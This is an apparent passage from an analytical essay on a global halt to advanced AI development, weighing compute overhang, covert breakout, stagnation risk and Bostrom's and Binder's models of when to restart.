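*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes lifting a halt once humanity has good reason to be confident that developing advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe. Countries might first set up an international project to develop it slowly and cautiously, modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Meanwhile, governments would permit more uses of AI as they came to understand it better. Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A as aiming for a similar middle speed, since going too fast could cause social upheaval or produce AI that its developers can't control.

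Governments would have to release the overhang gradually, which could take years. Suppose that after a ten-year halt they let the effective compute of the largest runs grow tenfold a year, somewhat slower than before the halt. If chips kept improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 1.3-fold, the limit would catch up with what developers could afford after about three and a half years. If algorithms improved threefold a year instead, it would take more than sixteen years. Until then, any developer could gain by ignoring the limit, so a gradual restart would need nearly as much inspection as the halt itself.

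In return, safety researchers could test their work on slightly stronger systems at each step, and governments could stop again if something went wrong. The main difficulty would be agreeing that the conditions for restarting had been met. Belrose expects this to become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research. A government that lost patience could turn a planned restart into a race.

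### A race after an agreement collapses

In a race, two or more states would try to use the whole overhang as fast as they could. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement could leave a great deal of compute unused for improving AI, which could lead to very fast progress once the agreement dissolved. According to Astral Codex Ten, Matthew Barnett also feared a disastrous release of the compute overhang if an indefinite pause collapsed.

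According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026, a shortage of compute might prevent AI systems from improving their successors at an explosive rate if there is no halt. If a halt breaks down, a large stock of unused chips could remove that shortage all at once. This can't make matters much worse for someone who already puts the risk of extinction at 99 per cent, but for someone who puts it at 10 per cent and expects no explosion, the unused chips could raise the risk dramatically.

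After training a model, a developer could use the same chips to run many copies of it and set them all to work on its successor. According to an estimate in a comment under AI Impacts' post, GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but needs only about eight to run, so the chips that trained such a model could run about 1,250 copies of it.

The states with the most chips and most experienced staff would probably lead. A country's advantage from before the halt would matter less after ten years because its rivals would have had time to learn its old methods. If the United States and China had both stopped, the outcome would depend largely on which country could convert its data centres first.

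Plan A would prevent either side from keeping its chips after breaking the agreement. According to Forethought, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia. Their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, so China could shut them down if it found that the United States had broken the deal. Destroying the hardware on both sides would remove most of the compute overhang, but both countries would still have their better algorithms and could use them on any chips they had hidden or later made.

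Safety research done during the halt would help most if it had produced methods that developers could apply quickly and cheaply. Gan's simulations treat the knowledge gained during a pause as fully useful afterwards, which is one reason longer pauses look so much safer in them. In a real race, though, rivals might skip any precaution that delayed them by a month. Methods tested only on weaker systems might also fail after a sudden 400-fold increase in effective compute.

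### A secret breakout

A defector would benefit from the overhang while the halt was still officially in force. A training run that once cost $10 billion might cost $25 million after ten years, and a successful defector could take a larger lead over everyone who had complied. felipecalerof points out that a growing overhang therefore makes cheating easier and more tempting.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about Plan A, report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open projects. This is reassuring under Plan A because the open projects keep improving for most of the agreement. In a complete halt, the open projects would stop improving, so a covert project would only have to surpass the most advanced AI from before the halt to take the lead.

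How soon that happens depends partly on when the project begins. In Gan's model, the catch-up time roughly halves during the first two years of a pause. This result is nearly the same whether the leader would need a year and a half or three years of full-speed work to surpass human scientists. A covert project much smaller than the national programme in that model would have to make up most of the difference with better algorithms, and would have fewer chips for running copies of its AI.

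If other countries discovered the project in time, they could resume AI development with nearly all the world's chips and probably overtake it. The overhang would then put the defector at a disadvantage, but the halt would be over and countries would be racing to build advanced AI. If nobody discovered the project, or its AI had already learned to improve itself quickly, the other countries' larger stock of chips might not help them.

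A slower project would have more time to study each new system and could read any safety research that other countries had published, but its developers might be less interested in doing either. Belrose expects illegal laboratories to care less about safety than legal ones, and people who thought the danger was great would be less likely to break the halt. Even a careful defector would have to judge its own system without outside reviewers, because asking for their help would reveal the project.

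## Whether an unstable halt removes the fear of stagnation

If a permanent halt succeeded, humanity would never get whatever safe superintelligence could offer. Some writers consider that loss the same kind of catastrophe as extinction. An unstable halt might seem to avoid it, because a halt that is bound to fail can't hold humanity back forever.

### Why permanent stagnation could be a catastrophe

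*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers outcomes in which humanity survives, including what Bostrom called crunches, where technology never takes people far beyond their present abilities and lifespans.

One of these crunches resembles an overly effective halt. A religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, its government uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible, and technological progress stops for good. Bostrom added that the world could also get stuck without such a government, since progress has stood still in many places for long periods. In 2002 he thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction, but wrote that they would need a closer look if technological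 development slowed substantially. A worldwide halt on AI could be such a slowdown.

Giving up superintelligence for good would also leave humanity exposed to dangers that superintelligence might have removed. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from all sources other than AI, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at about 0.1 per cent a year. At that rate, humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. Without advanced AI, humanity would need another way to lower the risk.

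Carlsmith thinks never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake. Whether he is right depends partly on values, because someone content with human life as it is might not see it as a catastrophe. It also depends on how much humanity could achieve without superintelligence. A halt confined to AI would leave medicine and most other research legal, so progress might continue slowly for centuries.

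### What people alive today could lose

Even a temporary halt can harm people now living. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

The simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everybody the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it then raises life expectancy if

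(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 per cent.

Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be p₀ today and falls at a continuous rate r each year. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The wait that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

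t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

and if the formula gives a negative number, they do best without any wait. With Bostrom's death rates, a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about nine years. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves too little to be worth the deaths.

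These results weigh only the interests of people alive today, although most of the loss from extinction would fall on people who would otherwise have been born later. Bostrom left their interests for another paper, but he warns in the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it may never be written. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

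The paper has nevertheless drawn criticism from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who calls it an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*). By the paper's reasoning, older people such as Häggström, who is 58, should be in more of a hurry than the young because they have less time to wait.

Carlsmith's more technical objection is that Bostrom's assumption of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, when the actual figure is about 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's own count of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. The lower rate is right for the next few years, but the higher one becomes more accurate over several decades, as the people now alive grow old. At 0.75 per cent, the best wait in the first example rises from nine years to twenty.

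### How long an unstable halt would last

The reply to the fear that a halt would cause permanent stagnation is that the halt itself could not be permanent. This reply relies on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which implies that somebody would eventually build superintelligence as long as the rest of science continued.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the chance of breakdown rises. With a constant chance of 0.1 per cent a year, a halt has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century. Now suppose that the yearly chance starts at h and grows continuously at a rate g. The probability that the halt is still in force after t years is

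S(t) = exp[−(h/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)]

If the annual risk that the halt fails starts at 0.1 per cent (h) and grows at a continuously compounded rate of 10 per cent a year (g), the halt has a 23 per cent chance of lasting 50 years and almost no chance of lasting 100. The chance that it has failed reaches 50 per cent at about year 42.

The starting chance and the growth rate are both guesses, and 10 per cent a year is a low guess for the growth rate. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, a training run becomes ten times cheaper in just under six years, even if algorithms don't improve. If the chance of breakdown grows 10 per cent a year, it less than doubles in that time. That could happen if few of the newly capable groups wanted to break the ban, or if governments caught most of those that tried. If the chance rose in proportion to computing per dollar, the halt would have an even chance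 of failing within 14 years.

The outcome would be different if costs stopped falling. If chips and algorithms both reached their limits after 20 years, and nothing else made a breakdown more likely, the yearly chance of one would level off at about 0.7 per cent. Governments might also stop costs from falling by dismantling the factories that make advanced chips.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
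|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| Grows for 10 years, then stays level | 88% | 77% | 7% |
| Grows for 20 years, then stays level | 75% | 52% | under 0.1% |
| Grows for 30 years, then stays level | 55% | 20% | almost none |
| Keeps growing | 23% | almost none | almost none |

A floor that arrived early could therefore turn a halt of a few decades into one of a few centuries. It could not make the halt permanent, because that would require the yearly chance of breakdown to keep shrinking. If that chance began at 1 per cent and declined by 2 per cent a year, as it might if the ban became entrenched, the halt would have a 61 per cent chance of never breaking down. The reply to the fear of stagnation therefore depends on the assumption that the yearly chance won't keep shrinking in this way.

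The instability of a halt also does little for people who are alive when the halt begins. At the death rate Bostrom uses, about two-thirds of them would be dead by year 42. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a good future has to include the people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years away would count as an existential disaster. He left open whether to define a good future that way. By that definition, a halt that lasts fifty years and then fails is nearly as bad as a permanent one.

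### Breakdown or lock-in

Even for humanity as a whole, the prospect that a halt would break down offers little comfort, because whoever resumed development would probably be less cautious than those who kept to the ban. Bostrom warns that without tight global enforcement, development would continue only in the least cooperative states or in secret programmes run by countries that had signed. In an extreme case, the halt would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could govern it.

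If tight enforcement worked everywhere, no country would be left where AI development could continue, and Bostrom thinks a moratorium would then be more likely to become permanent. The surveillance needed to enforce it could also push the world towards totalitarian government. A halt made to last in this way might therefore cause the stagnation that its instability was supposed to prevent.

Restarting could be postponed forever without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares the decision to restart with that of a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. Each time the planned date arrives, people decide to wait and set another. Delay could also continue without weakness of will, because if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless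 postponement in most circumstances, and worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing. A halt that was safe from breakdown would probably need one of these.

The countries that imposed the halt could also avoid both breakdown and lock-in by ending it deliberately, as Plan A would by setting a restart date in advance. On the figures above, a halt has a 98 per cent chance of lasting ten years, 94 per cent of lasting twenty and 83 per cent of lasting thirty. Governments that meant to restart within two or three decades could therefore accept imperfect enforcement and still probably reach their chosen date.

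Some pauses also end by themselves. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom also thinks the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Neither pause would need a permanent enforcement body, but a developer with a lead of a few months couldn't pause for long.

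Lock-in also requires more than the power to inspect data centres and shut them down. To stop progress for good, a regime would have to prevent its successors from changing their minds, and probably hold back other sciences that could lead to the same capabilities. A breakdown of the halt might also be less harmful than the dilemma suggests, since a coalition that discovered a secret project could restart its own programme and overtake it.

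But a halt could become oppressive and then collapse. Governments might extend surveillance each decade as computing got cheaper, and lose control anyway. People would have lived under an oppressive regime for fifty years and still have faced a reckless restart. This is most likely if a halt has no planned end, because whenever enforcement began to fail, its supporters could only tighten it again or give up.

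### Ending a halt on purpose

Ending a halt deliberately requires a condition that people can recognise as met. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, that condition is safety. They quote a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, which calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. The council in charge of the agreement would begin with only the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues want changes to the rules to keep requiring the consent of only a few governments, so that they can be made quickly.

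A small council could relax the rules as easily as it tightened them, which makes lock-in less likely than under a treaty that needed every member's consent. Agreeing on the evidence would be harder. Scher and colleagues say that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to make advanced AI share human values. If that were still true after thirty years, the council would have no sound basis for lifting the halt. A broad scientific consensus might also never form, because some experts would probably always doubt a system that no one had yet built.

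Carlsmith thinks very high standards, such as a formal proof of safety, could keep governments waiting after the remaining danger from AI had fallen below the danger of waiting. Carlsmith would instead have them approve development one step at a time. A developer that wanted to build a somewhat more capable system would first have to show that this step was safe enough, and the restrictions would continue to apply at the next level. The standard could change with circumstances. For instance, regulators might accept a larger risk from approved projects if unapproved ones were catching up.

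Stepwise approval has the advantages of any gradual restart, and it avoids the single decision at which Bostrom's swimmer balks. Within one country, it could resemble aircraft certification. Companies would submit evidence to a regulator that builds no AI itself, and they would keep competing with each other.

Approval would be much harder to arrange between rival states. International reviewers might need to see the methods used to build an American system before they could judge it, and the American government would expect some reviewers to pass those methods to China. Any secret projects could then use the methods too, so the approval process would speed up the algorithmic progress that makes a halt unstable. Carlsmith mentions several possible remedies, such as sharing all the methods openly or using AI systems to check the evidence without revealing it. Open sharing would end the leading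 country's advantage in algorithms, and it isn't clear that the other remedies would work.

Human enhancement is a third possibility. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book for a global ban of unlimited duration, but they don't want humanity to give up superintelligence for ever. They suggest using the time to make people more intelligent, so that researchers cleverer than today's geniuses can work out how to build it safely. Enhanced people might also make many discoveries without superintelligence, which would reduce the loss if the halt proved permanent.

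Enhancing people could take longer than the halt lasts. Carlsmith expects any method that works on biological brains to take well over a decade, because scientists would have to develop it, apply it and then wait for the enhanced people to do their research. Suppose that a safe way of editing embryos took ten years to develop, the children took another 25 to become researchers, and they solved the problem in ten more. The halt would have to last 45 years, and on the figures above it has a 41 per cent chance of lasting that long.

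Whole brain emulation, copying the workings of a human brain into a computer, could be faster once it existed, because an emulated researcher could run at high speed and in many copies. Carlsmith thinks the technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a much larger effort might make a big difference. But it would need powerful computers, so a halt that had dismantled them would block this way out of stagnation too. It also has dangers like those of AI. In 2002 Bostrom described an emulated mind that keeps improving itself, becomes far more intelligent than everybody else and prevents others from following.

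### Whether a failed halt would be worth it

A halt that was certain to fail could still be worthwhile if the time gained lowered the risk from AI by enough. Carlsmith estimates that each year of waiting exposes humanity to about 0.1 percentage points of existential risk from other causes, and each person now alive to about a 0.75 per cent chance of dying. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

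The same comparison applies to a halt that breaks down. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the halt fails in year 42. The wait adds about 4 percentage points of risk from other causes. If published safety research lowered the risk by 2 per cent a year even for a defector, the danger at the breakdown would be about 21 per cent, a reduction that far outweighs the added 4 points. If the defector ignored the research, the danger would still be 50 per cent, and humanity would have taken the extra 4 points for nothing. If the overhang made the restart more dangerous than building superintelligence today, the halt would have done harm, although most people alive at its start would have lived out their lives before it failed.

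Waiting could also do more or less harm than Carlsmith's figures suggest. Existing AI systems may make biological attacks easier, so other risks could rise during a halt. But safe superintelligence might take many years to remove those risks, in which case delaying it would do less harm. Better medicine could also reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom's example is a treatment that within five years cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent. With that treatment, about as many people now alive would die during a 50-year wait as would die during a wait of less than ten years without it.

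For humanity as a whole, the best time to restart could be decades away. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the other risks humanity faces while it waits. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by no more than the extra year would lower the chance of surviving until launch. If the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, and other risks stay at 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is about 38 years, by which time the risk from AI is about 0.9 per cent. If the risk from AI falls by only 2 per cent a year, the best wait is about 117 years, and the risk at launch is still nearly 5 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational.

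An unstable halt might not last that long, so a planned restart should come sooner. The table below combines the rising chance of breakdown used earlier with a risk from AI that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. It assumes that a restart after a breakdown would use none of the safety research and so still carry a 50 per cent risk. It leaves out risks from other causes, which would add at most about one percentage point per decade.

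| Planned restart | Chance the halt lasts until then | Risk at a planned restart | Overall risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| After 10 years | 98% | 17% | 18% |
| After 20 years | 94% | 6% | 9% |
| After 30 years | 83% | 2% | 10% |
| After 40 years | 59% | 0.7% | 21% |
| After 50 years | 23% | 0.3% | 39% |
| Never | 0% | none planned | 50% |

The overall risk is lowest, at about 8 per cent, if the restart is planned for year 23. After that, each further year of delay adds more risk through the growing chance of a breakdown than it removes through safety research. If a breakdown carried a 70 per cent risk instead of 50, a restart after 20 years would still bring the overall risk down to about 10 per cent, but a halt with no planned end would leave humanity worse off than no halt at all.

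The rate of safety progress is the weakest of these assumptions. If research lowered the risk by only 2 per cent a year, the best time to restart would be after about 31 years, and the overall risk would still be 31 per cent. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system that is ready to be scaled up to superintelligence, because they can then test that system instead of guessing about it from weaker models. He would therefore move quickly to that point and then pause for a few months or years. Researchers would learn more each year in a halt that began then than during the decades of a halt that began much earlier, but the later halt would be far easier to break, since a thief would need to copy only one model.
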